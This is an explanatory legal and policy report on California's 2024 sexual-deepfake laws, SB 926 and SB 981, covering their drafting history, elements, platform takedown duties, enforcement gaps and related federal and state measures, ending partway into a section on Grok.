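# California's 2024 Laws on Sexual Deepfakes: SB 926 and SB 981

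## Why did California pass two laws on sexual deepfakes in 2024?

SB 926 and SB 981 are California laws on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, usually made with AI, that show a real person nude or in a sexual act. Senator Aisha Wahab, a Democrat from Hayward, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 19 September 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. SB 926 makes it a misdemeanor for a person to make and spread such an image if doing so causes the person depicted serious emotional distress. SB 981 requires social media platforms that host these images to take reports from the people depicted, hide a reported image during a review, and remove it if the review supports the report.

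California already had a criminal law against "revenge porn" and a civil law that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. But prosecutors had concluded that the criminal law did not cover fakes, and the civil law was little help to victims who did not know who had made the picture. These weaknesses became more serious once children could make convincing fakes on a phone.

### What legislators were reacting to

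The word "deepfake" combines "deep learning", the kind of AI behind the technique, and "fake". Early sexual deepfakes were mostly face swaps, in which someone put an actress's or model's face onto another woman's body in an existing video. *SB 981* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee staff's analysis of that bill, quoted press reports from 2019 that software had already made this surprisingly easy. Generative AI, which produces new images instead of splicing old ones, then made sexual deepfakes far easier to create.

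Legislators worried most about nudify apps, which take a photo of a clothed person and return an image of the same person with a computer-generated nude body. The user needs no editing skill, and the photo can be one that the victim posted herself. In *SB 926* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described these apps as cheap and phone-based, and warned that boys in California's middle and high schools could use them on their classmates. Its staff relied on an April 2024 New York Times report about boys in several states who had run pictures of girls at events like proms through such apps. Some had then shared the results in the lunchroom, on the school bus or in group chats.

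Two episodes recur in the record. In the first, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X, formerly Twitter, and on other platforms in January 2024. A press release from the Office of Senator Aisha Wahab, *Senator Aisha Wahab’s Digital Identity Theft Bill Sent to Governor’s Desk*, reported that one video drew over 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours before X blocked it, but gave no source for the count. The Assembly committee's staff instead described a series of images that X took down over several days, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

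Wahab used the case mainly to draw attention to victims who aren't famous. At an April hearing covered in Courthouse News's *California legislative committee approves deepfake bill*, she said that most people affected, including high school and college students, do not have a world-famous performer's resources. When Newsom signed the bills, she said in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) that an ordinary person lacks the celebrity to get such material removed from the internet in under 24 hours. This is an argument for SB 981, since a criminal law does not get a picture taken down the same day.

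The second episode took place at a school in Southern California. Sixteen eighth-graders were victims, and the superintendent, Michael Bregy, called five eighth-graders "egregiously involved". The Assembly committee's staff took the account from the Daily Mail and did not name the school. It may well be the Beverly Hills middle school that the Senate Committee on Public Safety cited in *SB 926* (2024), which had expelled students for allegedly sharing doctored nudes of classmates. Other California schools faced similar allegations that spring, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff cited a Los Angeles Times report on an investigation at Laguna Beach High School.

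The school cases are strong evidence that ordinary girls had become targets. But they support SB 926 in particular less than they seem to, because in August 2024 the Legislature limited the new crime to adult offenders, which would have excluded the five eighth-graders.

Backers of both bills also cited figures from Sensity AI, a company that tracks deepfakes. By its count, 90 to 95% of deepfakes online were nonconsensual pornography, and about 90% of those showed women. Wahab's office dated the statistic to 2021, and the Los Angeles County District Attorney wrote, in a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 981* (2024), that Sensity had been tracking deepfake videos since December 2018. The data therefore came before most of the generative AI boom that the bills were meant to address. The data also covered videos, while nudify apps mostly produce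 still images, and an image shared in a private group chat is unlikely to appear in any count of deepfakes online.

People also tended to drop the number's qualifications when they repeated it. Wahab's statements for the committees applied it to "all online deepfakes", and by the April hearing, according to Courthouse News, the claim was that almost 100% of such images were nonconsensual. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's staff added older figures from a 2019 study by the company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfakes posted online were sexually explicit and that 99% of those showed women who worked in entertainment. Deeptrace later became Sensity, so its study is not an independent check on the earlier number.

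Public debate about deepfakes was largely about elections and fake news, but the figures show that most of the deepfakes anyone had counted were pornography of women who had not agreed to it. The figures don't show how many Californians were affected. The 2019 study also can't show that schoolgirls were at risk, because nearly all the victims in it were entertainers, but legislators had news reports of such cases. The Assembly committee's staff cited an estimate that more than 100,000 deepfake images and videos were posted every day. They attributed it to the anti-sexual-assault organization RAINN, through an ABC News story, and did not explain how it was calculated.

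### Why existing law did not reach a fake

California passed its revenge porn statute, Penal Code section 647(j)(4), in 2013. It was among the first states to make revenge porn a crime, and by April 2024 a total of 48 states and the District of Columbia had laws on the subject. The original version left out pictures that victims had taken of themselves; the Legislature added those a year later. To convict someone under the statute as it stood before SB 926, a prosecutor had to prove all of the following:

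- The defendant intentionally distributed an image of an identifiable person's intimate body parts, or of that person in a sexual act.
- The people involved had agreed or understood that the image would stay private.
- The defendant knew, or should have known, that distributing it would cause serious emotional distress.
- The person depicted did suffer that distress.

This fits the case the Legislature had in mind in 2013, in which a woman sends her boyfriend a nude photo, they break up, and he posts it. Suppose instead that a stranger downloads her holiday picture, runs it through a nudify app and posts the result. Her distress may be just as bad, and the stranger may know that it will be, but the case fails on the other two elements.

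The District Attorney's office asked its High Tech Crimes and Appellate divisions whether it could prosecute such a case, and they concluded that it could not. The office's letter, reproduced on CalMatters' *SB 926* (2024), a page that collects the bill's versions and analyses, gives two reasons. A fake image does not show the victim's real intimate body parts, and nobody can have agreed to keep an image private if the victim never knew it existed.

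This was the office's own reading, and the letter cites no court decision for it. The first reason is perhaps open to argument, since a prosecutor might say that a picture with a woman's recognizable face is an image of her even if the body is fake. The second is much harder to dispute. The privacy requirement was the core of the 2013 law, which punished a breach of trust, and the Senate Committee on Public Safety's staff pointed out that the maker of a deepfake may often be someone the victim has never met, so there is no trust to breach. Covering fakes required a new offense without the privacy requirement, which SB 926 added as a separate clause in the same statute.

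Civil law already gave victims more protection than criminal law did. Under Civil Code section 1708.86, as it stood in 2024, a person who appeared in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who had created and intentionally disclosed it, if the creator knew or reasonably should have known that the person had not consented. The person could also sue anyone who had passed on material made by someone else, but had to show that the defendant actually knew the person had not consented to its creation. The section made exceptions for disclosures in legal proceedings and police work, and for material of legitimate public concern or political or newsworthy value.

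District Attorney George Gascón went too far when he said, after the signing, that victims had been left with "no recourse", because they already had a right to sue. But it is hard to sue someone who posts anonymously, and a victim has to pay for a lawyer, at least at first. A judgment against the person who first posted an image also does not by itself remove the copies. Gascón was more careful in his letter on SB 981, where he said that a "smattering" of civil and criminal laws left most victims without a remedy.

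Even a strong criminal law would have left the image online during the prosecution, which Gascón's letter noted takes months and sometimes more than a year. Reddit had banned nonconsensual nude images in early 2015, and Twitter and Facebook soon did the same, but Wahab complained that platforms still made it hard for people to get such images removed and that every delay did more harm. A 2023 California law, AB 1394, already required social media platforms to take reports of suspected child sexual abuse material and to block it. SB 981 set up a similar procedure for sexual deepfakes, whatever the victim's age.

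### How the bills passed

Neither bill concerned deepfakes when Wahab introduced it. SB 926 would have required the state's Transportation Agency to draw up a plan for merging the San Francisco Bay Area's transit agencies. SB 981, whose earlier versions appear on CalMatters' *SB 981* (2024), was a placeholder about when police may arrest someone for a retail theft that officers did not witness. Wahab replaced the contents of both bills on 20 March 2024, which is why FastDemocracy's *SB 926* (2024) lists that bill under the Senate's transportation committee for its first weeks.

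A 2019 bill to outlaw nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, SB 564, stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, but the 2024 bills met almost no resistance. SB 926 drew no registered opposition, and both times it reached the Senate floor, it was placed on the special consent calendar, which is for bills expected to be uncontroversial. Most of its supporters were police associations. TechNet, a technology industry group, supported both bills, and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, supported SB 981. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 981 on free speech and federal law grounds, but no votes against the bill were recorded on the floor of either house.

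| | SB 926 | SB 981 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 12 January 2024 | 29 January 2024 |
| Rewritten to cover sexual deepfakes | 20 March | 20 March |
| Senate vote | 38-0, 24 May | 36-0, 13 May |
| Assembly vote | 75-0, 28 August | 73-0, 12 August |
| Senate vote on the Assembly's changes | 40-0, 30 August | 40-0, 19 August |
| Signed | 19 September | 19 September |
| Statutes of 2024 | Chapter 289 | Chapter 292 |
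| In force | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 |

The Assembly voted 75-0 for SB 926, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). A Senate analysis from the evening of 28 August gives the vote as 48-0 but notes that the roll call was not yet available, and a version from the following day gives 75-0. The lower number was probably an unfinished count, since members can ask to add their votes after the fact. Eight members did so for SB 981, and the 73 votes printed in the *Assembly Journal* for 12 August include theirs. LegiScan's *CA SB981* (2024) gives the same total.

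The legislative records also disagree about who sponsored SB 926. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that proposes or promotes it, not the legislator who carries it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff named the Crime Victims Alliance as sponsor on the first page of their analysis, but marked the District Attorney's office as sponsor in the list of supporters at the end. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff named both. The Senate's analyses, from the first hearing in April to the final one in August, name only the District Attorney, and the alliance is missing even from the final list of supporters. The safest reading is that the District Attorney's office was the sponsor throughout and the alliance was a co-sponsor for part of that time. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff recorded no outside sponsor for SB 981 in April, but by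 July the District Attorney's office was sponsoring that bill too.

People also mix up who gets credit for the two laws, partly because Newsom signed a third AI bill on the same day. SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker of Menlo Park, requires widely used generative AI systems to put hidden markers in what they produce. Becker was a coauthor of SB 926 but not of SB 981. *Governor Gavin Newsom Signs Groundbreaking LADA-Sponsored AI Porn Bills Into Law* (2024), from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, lists SB 981's coauthors as Senator Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, a Republican from Yucaipa, and Assembly Member Akilah Weber, a Democrat from La Mesa.

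## What does SB 926 make a crime, and has anyone been charged?

SB 926 added a new crime, which this report calls the deepfake clause, at Penal Code section 647(j)(4)(A)(ii), next to the original revenge porn offense. As of early December 2026, there were no known public reports of a charge under the clause, though there may have been unreported cases.

### What a prosecutor has to show

The legal information site WomensLaw's *647. Disorderly conduct* reproduces the section as it stood in March 2025. A conviction under the deepfake clause depends on six things:

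- The defendant was at least 18 at the time.
- The defendant intentionally created the image and distributed it, or caused someone else to distribute it.
- The image shows an intimate body part of another identifiable person, or shows that person in intercourse, sodomy, oral copulation, sexual penetration or masturbation.
- A reasonable person would believe, from the way the image was made, that it is an authentic image of that person.
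- The person distributing it knew or should have known that this would cause serious emotional distress.
- The person depicted did suffer that distress.

"Intimate body part" means the genitals, the anus or, for a female, the breast below the top of the areola, if the part is bare or clearly visible through clothing. A fake of a woman in an opaque bikini is therefore outside the clause, even if she finds it humiliating. The person depicted is "identifiable" if someone, including the victim herself, could recognize her, even if nobody establishes her name.

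The realism requirement excludes cartoons and crudely pasted composites. The text doesn't settle whether a convincing fake captioned "AI" meets the requirement. The caption arguably doesn't matter, because the test concerns how the image was created, but a defendant would answer that no reasonable person who read the caption was fooled.

Under SB 926, a person can be guilty if he should have known that distributing the image would cause serious emotional distress, even if he didn't intend that. So a man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke can be guilty even if he hoped she would never see it. Summaries of the law often get this wrong. Even the bill's sponsor, the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, announced that SB 926 criminalizes distribution "with the intent to cause serious emotional distress".

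The error probably comes from the first version of the revenge porn statute, which did require intent to cause distress. A California court upheld that version in *People v. Iniguez* (2016), and people still describe the statute as if it required that intent. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1856* (2024), a staff analysis of a rival deepfake bill by Assembly Member Tri Ta, also treated intent as part of the offense, a few pages after correctly quoting the "knows or should know" wording.

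### How the wording changed

The clause doesn't mention consent either, although the first draft did. The drafts and digests on CalMatters show four changes that matter:

| Draft (2024) | What changed |
|---|---|
| 20 March | Covered anyone who distributed a digitally created or altered sexual image and knew, or should have known, that the person depicted had not consented to its distribution |
| 24 April | Dropped the consent element and added the test of whether a reasonable person would think the image authentic |
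| 16 May | Added the word "creates" |
| 19 August | Limited the crime to adults |

The change was easy to miss because the Senate Appropriations Committee's staff still listed knowledge of non-consent as an element when they analyzed the April draft. Dropping that element gives prosecutors one less thing to prove. In most cases the result will be the same, because a woman who agreed to the release of an image is unlikely to be seriously distressed by it, and the distributor would have had little reason to expect distress. But consent is not a separate defense. A performer who licensed her likeness for a sex scene and was horrified by the result might have a complaint under the statute's wording.

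The Legislature also applied the revenge porn statute's four exceptions to the new crime. It is not an offense to distribute an image:

- in the course of reporting unlawful activity
- to comply with a subpoena or other court order, for use in a legal proceeding
- in the course of a lawful public proceeding
- where the distribution relates to a matter of public concern or public interest.

The exception for matters of public concern doesn't cover an image merely because the person in it is a public figure. Satire and art have no exception of their own, so a defendant would have to argue that the image is a matter of public concern or that nobody would think it was real.

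### Who is covered and who is not

Applied to some ordinary cases, the clause is narrower than its supporters' descriptions suggest.

| Case | A crime under the deepfake clause? |
|---|---|
| A man makes a fake nude of a colleague and posts it | Yes, if it is convincing and she suffers serious distress |
| A friend who had no part in making it forwards it | Probably not |
| Someone makes one and keeps it | No, because there is no distribution |
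| The victim never learns of it | No, because there is no distress |
| The maker is 16 | No |

Sending an image to even one friend counts as distributing it, because "distribute" includes giving possession. The court in *Iniguez* readily treated a Facebook post as distribution. It is less clear whether privately showing a friend the image on one's own phone counts, since the friend gets no copy and the showing isn't public.

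The distress requirement could also be met even if the victim doesn't initially know about the image. If the police discover it and tell her, she may be distressed then, and the clause doesn't set a time by which the distress has to occur.

The main problem of interpretation is whether the clause covers the friend who forwards the image. The clause applies to a person who "intentionally creates and distributes or causes to be distributed" an image, which can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the defendant must have created the image and either distributed it or caused its distribution, so people who only share it would not be guilty under it. On the second, "creates and distributes" is one way to commit the crime and "causes to be distributed" is another. Someone who had no part in making the image would then be guilty if he got another person to spread it, because the statute defines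 causing distribution as arranging it, specifically requesting it or intentionally bringing it about through someone else.

Under the second reading, a person who asks a friend to post a fake would commit a crime, but a person who posts the same fake without having made it would not. The Legislature is unlikely to have wanted that result.

The drafting history also favors the first reading. In April, staff of the Senate Committee on Public Safety warned that the bill could make criminals of people who shared a deepfake they had not made and believed to be real. The May amendment that added "creates" removes most of that risk, and later committee summaries mostly describe a crime of creating *and* distributing. But the Senate Appropriations Committee described the amendment as one to "clarify" that the offense applies to people who create images, which sounds more like an extension than a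 limit. In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff also wrote in one passage that the bill covered those who "create or distribute". Still, courts generally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, so a prosecutor who charged someone only for sharing a deepfake would be taking a considerable risk.

Ta's AB 1856 would have clearly covered people who share deepfakes, since it punished distribution regardless of who made the deepfake. Its wording never became part of section 647. This leaves a large gap in practice, because a fake can do most of its damage after other people start sharing it, and in a school or office fifty people may pass on a picture that one person made.

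### Why minors are exempt

The exemption for minors excludes many of the cases that prompted the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) reports that five Beverly Hills eighth-graders were expelled for making and sharing fake nudes of 16 girls in their grade. The Assembly's analysis gives the same numbers for an unnamed school, so the two school stories that legislators heard were almost certainly about the same case.

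District Attorney George Gascón's office had proposed wording with no age limit. It continued to sponsor SB 926 after the August amendment, and it did not mention the exemption when it announced the new law.

The published analyses of SB 926 record the change to exempt minors but don't explain it. The likeliest explanation is that Wahab brought her bill into line with the rival bill, AB 1856, which already applied only to adults. On 7 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff pointed out that AB 1856 exempted minors and SB 926 did not, and 12 days later SB 926 had the same exemption. The nearest thing to a stated reason is a guess about AB 1856 from June, when the Senate Committee on Public Safety's staff wrote that its age limit was "likely" a response to opponents' fears that the law would over-criminalize young people. The only registered opponent of AB 1856 was the California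 Public Defenders Association, and the argument printed from its letter is about free speech and the existing right to sue, not children.

The exemption is defensible. A 13-year-old with a free app may have little idea of the harm he is doing, and a school can act faster than a court. The superintendent who disciplined the five eighth-graders said that children "are still learning and growing". But the Legislature had less sweeping options, such as keeping the offense for minors and leaving them to the juvenile courts, which focus on rehabilitation. Instead, the clause does not apply to anyone who was under 18 at the time. In supporting AB 1856, the California District Attorneys Association argued that deepfakes were a growing problem in high schools and middle schools, even though the bill excluded nearly all the pupils.

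A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate may still face criminal charges. Section 647(j) does not prevent punishment under any other law with a heavier penalty, and the laws on child sexual abuse material carry far heavier penalties. A prosecutor dealing with a 16-year-old may therefore have to choose between bringing a very serious charge and bringing none.

### Penalties

A first offense under the deepfake clause carries up to six months in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The maximums rise to one year and $2,000 if the victim was a minor or if the defendant has violated subdivision (j) before. That subdivision also covers peeping, secret filming and revenge porn that uses real images, so the earlier offense need not have involved a deepfake.

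The version of section 647 printed in SB 926 is not the one in force. AB 1874, AB 1962 and SB 1414 also amended the section in 2024, and when bills from the same year overlap, the last to become law normally prevails. SB 926 included merged versions of the section, but they were to take effect only if it became law last. SB 926 became Chapter 289 on 19 September, before AB 1874, which CalMatters' *AB 1874* (2024) shows becoming Chapter 554 on 25 September.

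The merger did not change the deepfake clause, as the WomensLaw text shows. The revenge porn offense beside it now also covers real images that the distributor took without permission in a private setting or got by breaking into someone's accounts. The merged section also contains a new felony option, but only for a second or later offense of secretly recording an undressed minor, under paragraph (j)(3). Under (j)(4), a deepfake offense stays a misdemeanor however often the defendant repeats it and whatever the victim's age.

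A bill from the 2025–26 session, reproduced by LegiPlex, proposed amending section 647 again. Its opening findings are about sex trafficking and buying sex, so it probably does not affect these penalties.

SB 926 also does not require people convicted of the crime to register as sex offenders. Bills in 2020 and 2021 would have required registration for revenge porn, but both failed in the Assembly Public Safety Committee.

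### The enforcement record

The lack of reported charges is weak evidence about how often prosecutors use the clause. District attorneys in California's 58 counties routinely file misdemeanors without announcing them. A charge listed only as "647(j)(4)" could concern either a real image or a deepfake, since that paragraph covers both offenses.

Still, the lack of an announced conviction after nearly two years is notable, because prosecutors would normally publicize the first one under such a well-known law. Legislative staff had also allowed for the law being used regularly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis estimated that jailing offenders could cost between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars a year. At its figure of $29,000 per inmate per year, $1 million would pay for about 69 six-month sentences.

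The California cases that make the news mostly involve children, and prosecutors bring them under another law. AB 1831, by Assembly Member Marc Berman, extended the state's child pornography laws to AI-generated material in 2024. It makes possession alone a felony, so a prosecutor doesn't need to prove that the defendant made the image, shared it or distressed anyone. Dayton Aldrich pleaded guilty to one count of possession and received a year in county jail, two years of probation and lifetime registration as a sex offender, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. *Christopher Jon McAulay Charged With Possessing AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Gillies, 2026) reports that a Ventura man was arraigned in October 2026 on two felony counts of possessing such material. These two cases don't depend on the deepfake clause, so they aren't evidence that it is working.

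The publicly known prosecutions involving adult victims are federal. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in April 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. It can apply to someone who publishes an image but did not make it. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors can prove that the publisher intended harm instead of proving that harm occurred.

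ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted* reports that James Strahler, a 37-year-old Ohio man who harassed women with AI-generated sexual images, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, the Act's term for deepfakes. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so his case gives little indication of how courts will punish someone only for publishing a deepfake. The federal maximum for publishing a deepfake of an adult is two years in prison.

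The U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrests of Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, in May 2026. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) reports that the two men, who do not appear to be connected, are accused of making nude images and videos of female celebrities. The alleged conduct is close to what SB 926 was written for, but the federal charges carry a maximum sentence four times as long as California's for a first offense.

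### Why the clause is hard to use

The first difficulty is finding the offender. Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that fake nudes carry no identifying marks that lead back to the site that produced them. Even if prosecutors trace the account that posted an image, on the better reading of the clause they also have to prove that the account's owner created it, so a defendant could argue that someone else sent it to them. Proving who created the image could require records from a nudify app based abroad or the original files from a phone.

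Many offenders will also be outside California. Kaylin Hayman, a teenage actress from Ventura County, campaigned for AB 1831 after a man in Pennsylvania used her face to make explicit images. A California prosecutor may be able to charge someone in another state for harming a victim in California, but states seldom extradite people for misdemeanors. Federal prosecutors don't need extradition to bring a defendant from another state.

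Prosecutors also face a deadline. A 2021 law lets them bring a revenge porn case within a year of the offense's discovery, but no more than four years after the image was distributed. This deadline probably applies to the deepfake clause too, since the two offenses are in the same paragraph.

The distress element is the hardest on the victim because she will usually have to describe her distress to the police and perhaps to a jury, and the defense may question how serious it was. By contrast, AB 621, the 2025 law that widened civil liability for sexual deepfakes, lets a public prosecutor bring a civil case without proving that the person depicted suffered actual harm, according to The Mendocino Voice.

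## What must platforms do under SB 981, and who can make them comply?

A victim has to prove much less under SB 981 than under SB 926. She doesn't need to know who created the image or how old the creator is, and she doesn't have to describe her distress. The process starts when she reports the post to the platform. Enforcement is the weak point, since SB 981 contains no penalty of its own. As of early December 2026, no publicly known lawsuit or official action had cited it.

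### Which images and services the law covers

SB 981 uses the name "sexually explicit digital identity theft" for posting covered material on a social media platform. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 981* (2024), an image or video is covered material if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone created or altered it "through digitization".
- A reasonable person would take it for an image of an identifiable person's intimate body part, or of that person in one of several listed sexual acts.
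- The person reporting it is the person depicted, and she did not consent to the use of her likeness.
- The platform displays, stores or hosts it.

SB 981 does not cover unaltered real images or images with only minor edits, such as a change in brightness. If a man posts a real nude photo of his ex-girlfriend, SB 981 gives her no right to have it removed, even though he may have committed a crime under the revenge porn statute. A lawyer could argue that every digital photo is "created through digitization", because SB 981 doesn't define the phrase. But the law would then cover an untouched photo and not a slightly brightened copy, which the Legislature can't have meant.

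Only a report from the person depicted starts the law's deadlines, and that person must be a California resident with an account on the platform. A woman who has never used X would have to join it before she could report a fake of herself there. The April 2024 draft did not require an account. Minors who appear in child sexual abuse material can also report it through the system under AB 1394.

A service counts as a social media platform if connecting people socially is a substantial part of what it does and users can set up profiles, list their connections and post content for others to see. A nudify site that only produces images doesn't qualify because it doesn't connect its users with each other. SB 981 sets no minimum size for platforms. It exempts end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read, whether it is a separate app or part of a larger service. It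 also exempts services that tax-exempt charities and similar nonprofits own or operate.

The duties to hide and remove a post concern whether it is "publicly viewable", so they may also not cover a fake shared in a closed group chat, even if the chat is not encrypted. Some of the boys in the school cases used closed group chats.

### From report to removal

Suppose a woman reports a fake on 1 March and the platform confirms receipt on 3 March, the last day allowed.

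| What the platform must do | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that it received the report | 48 hours after the report | 3 March |
| Send her a written update | 7 days after the confirmation | 10 March |
| Decide whether there is a reasonable basis for the report | 30 days after the confirmation | 2 April |
| Decide, if the delay is beyond its reasonable control | 60 days after the first report | 30 April |
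| Hide the post during the review | None stated | Until the decision |
| Remove the post if there is a reasonable basis for the report | Immediately after the decision | 30 April at the latest |

A platform that needs the longer period must tell her in writing within 48 hours of learning that a delay is likely.

Since a review can take two months, the duty to hide the post in the meantime is the most valuable part of the procedure, yet oddly SB 981 sets no deadline for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff read the duty as requiring a platform to block the content as soon as someone reports it. This is the natural reading, because a post that stays up for most of the review has hardly been hidden "pending a determination".

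A platform could argue that the law, read literally, lets it leave up a reported post that turns out to be real or consensual. The duty applies to a reported instance of sexually explicit digital identity theft, and the committee's amendments removed wording that would have covered anything the person reporting it "reasonably believes" to qualify. But a platform can't know in advance which reports are accurate, so the safe course is to hide every reported post.

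The April draft also gave platforms 14 days to decide instead of 30, and required them to make reasonable efforts to find and block copies that nobody had reported. The final law doesn't require those efforts, so victims have to find and report each copy themselves.

SB 981 gives the person who posted the image no right to notice or an appeal, and it contains no penalty for a false report. After the seven-day update, the platform doesn't have to tell the victim what it decided or why, and she can't appeal if it rejects her report. Wahab told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that she intended to expand the law the following year, but the codified text, *Business and Professions Code § 22671* (2024), shows no amendment since.

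### What SB 981 adds to the federal rule

The Take It Down Act has largely overtaken this timetable by requiring platforms, since May 2026, to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The act covers real images as well as fakes, and the victim does not need an account or a California address. In the example above, the platform would have to remove the image by 3 March, when SB 981 requires only a confirmation.

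The federal procedure is now better for most victims, but SB 981 still helps in a few situations. SB 981 doesn't require a signature or a good-faith statement that the image is nonconsensual, both of which a valid federal request needs. If a platform doubts a report and wants time to investigate, SB 981 also requires it to keep the post hidden in the meantime and to update the victim in writing.

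The larger difference is who enforces the rules. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces the federal removal rule. SB 981 lets California prosecutors act if the commission does not.

### Who can sue a platform

SB 981 does not name an enforcer. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that prosecutors and others could enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the ban includes unlawful practices, a business that breaks another statute can usually be sued under the UCL, even if that statute gives nobody a right to sue.

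The California Supreme Court applied this idea broadly in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), allowing a for-profit company to sue a retailer for selling cigarettes to minors in violation of the Penal Code. Voters restricted such suits in 2004 by passing Proposition 64. The official *Proposition Summary* explained that private people could sue only if an unfair practice had injured them and caused them a financial or property loss.

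Under *Business and Professions Code section 17204*, the Attorney General and district attorneys can bring UCL cases. The city attorneys of San Francisco and of cities with more than 750,000 people can also bring them, as can some other local government lawyers. These government lawyers can seek a court order and, under *Business and Professions Code section 17206*, a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property to sue, and can get only a court order and restitution.

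This works badly for victims of sexual deepfakes, because humiliation is not a loss of money or property. A woman who lost her job over a deepfake or paid a company to find copies might qualify. A court could then order the platform to remove the image, but she would probably get little or no money. Restitution generally returns what the defendant took from the plaintiff, and a platform that ignored her report has usually taken nothing from her.

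Public prosecutors don't have to show such a loss, but the penalty is small for a large company. If a court counted each mishandled report as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 reports would owe at most $2.5 million. Prosecutors would also have to learn about the ignored reports from victims' complaints or an investigation, because SB 981 doesn't require platforms to publish how many reports they receive or how quickly they respond.

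The absence of known cases doesn't prove that platforms are ignoring the law. Some had similar procedures before it passed, and a prosecutor may have resolved a complaint privately. A lawsuit could also rely on SB 981 without attracting notice, since news reports often mention only a general UCL claim. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, for example, covers *Doe v. X.AI Corp.*, a proposed class action over an image made with the chatbot Grok. The article lists a UCL claim among many others but does not mention SB 981.

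### San Francisco's case against nudify sites

The best-known California case against companies began before SB 981 became law. In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the owners of 16 of the world's most-visited nudify sites on behalf of the people of California. He accused them of breaking state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, revenge porn and child pornography, as well as California's Unfair Competition Law.

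The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced the first results in June 2025. Ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, partly because some companies that register web addresses had cooperated. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites.

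Progress since then has been slower. Chiu gave an update in February 2026 in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). By then, 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California", and a second defendant had settled. Chiu expected the court to rule against at least three companies by default because they had not responded. Two of them have Estonian corporate names, and collecting a penalty from a foreign company that never came to court may be difficult. His office was still trying to deliver the lawsuit to another defendant.

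Chiu has also pressured the businesses that distribute these tools. In July 2026 he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudify apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Eight of the apps were in Apple's store and five were in Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026).

### What AB 621 added

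The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, gives officials a more direct way to pursue such companies. It amended Civil Code section 1708.86, which already let victims sue people who made or spread sexual deepfakes, so that a person or company is also liable for knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding that conduct. People who share a fake made by someone else are now liable if they should have known that the person depicted had not consented, whereas before they had to know it.

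The law is toughest on "deepfake pornography services", sites or apps whose primary purpose is to create this material. A court will presume that the operator of such a service knew the depicted person did not consent, unless the operator produces that person's express written consent. A disclaimer telling users not to make such images without permission is not a defense.

Another rule covers businesses that keep these services running. If a victim or public prosecutor sends such a business evidence of what it is supporting, and the business doesn't stop its support within 30 days, a court will presume that it is liable for helping. The rule could well cover app stores, payment companies and web hosts.

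| | SB 981, through the UCL | Section 1708.86, after AB 621 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Failing to handle a depicted person's report properly | Making and disclosing a fake, sharing one, or knowingly or recklessly helping |
| Public lawyers who can sue | The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers | The Attorney General and any district attorney, city attorney or county counsel |
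| Civil penalty per violation | Up to $2,500 | $25,000, or $50,000 if malicious |
| A victim's own lawsuit | Only if she lost money or property; no damages | Damages for harm, or a set sum of $1,500 to $50,000, rising to $250,000 for malice |

AB 621 is clearly the better tool against a company that produces sexual deepfakes, because a prosecutor doesn't have to wait for victims to find and report the images, and each violation costs the company at least ten times as much. SB 981 is still better suited to a platform that doesn't make the images but leaves them up after they are reported. AB 621 does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects, which may include much of what such a platform does.

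### Grok and the letter to xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, the chatbot built into X. In December 2025, xAI gave all users new tools for generating and editing images, and people began using them to digitally undress women and children in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in under two weeks, including 23,000 of children. Lawsuits described in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) cite that estimate.

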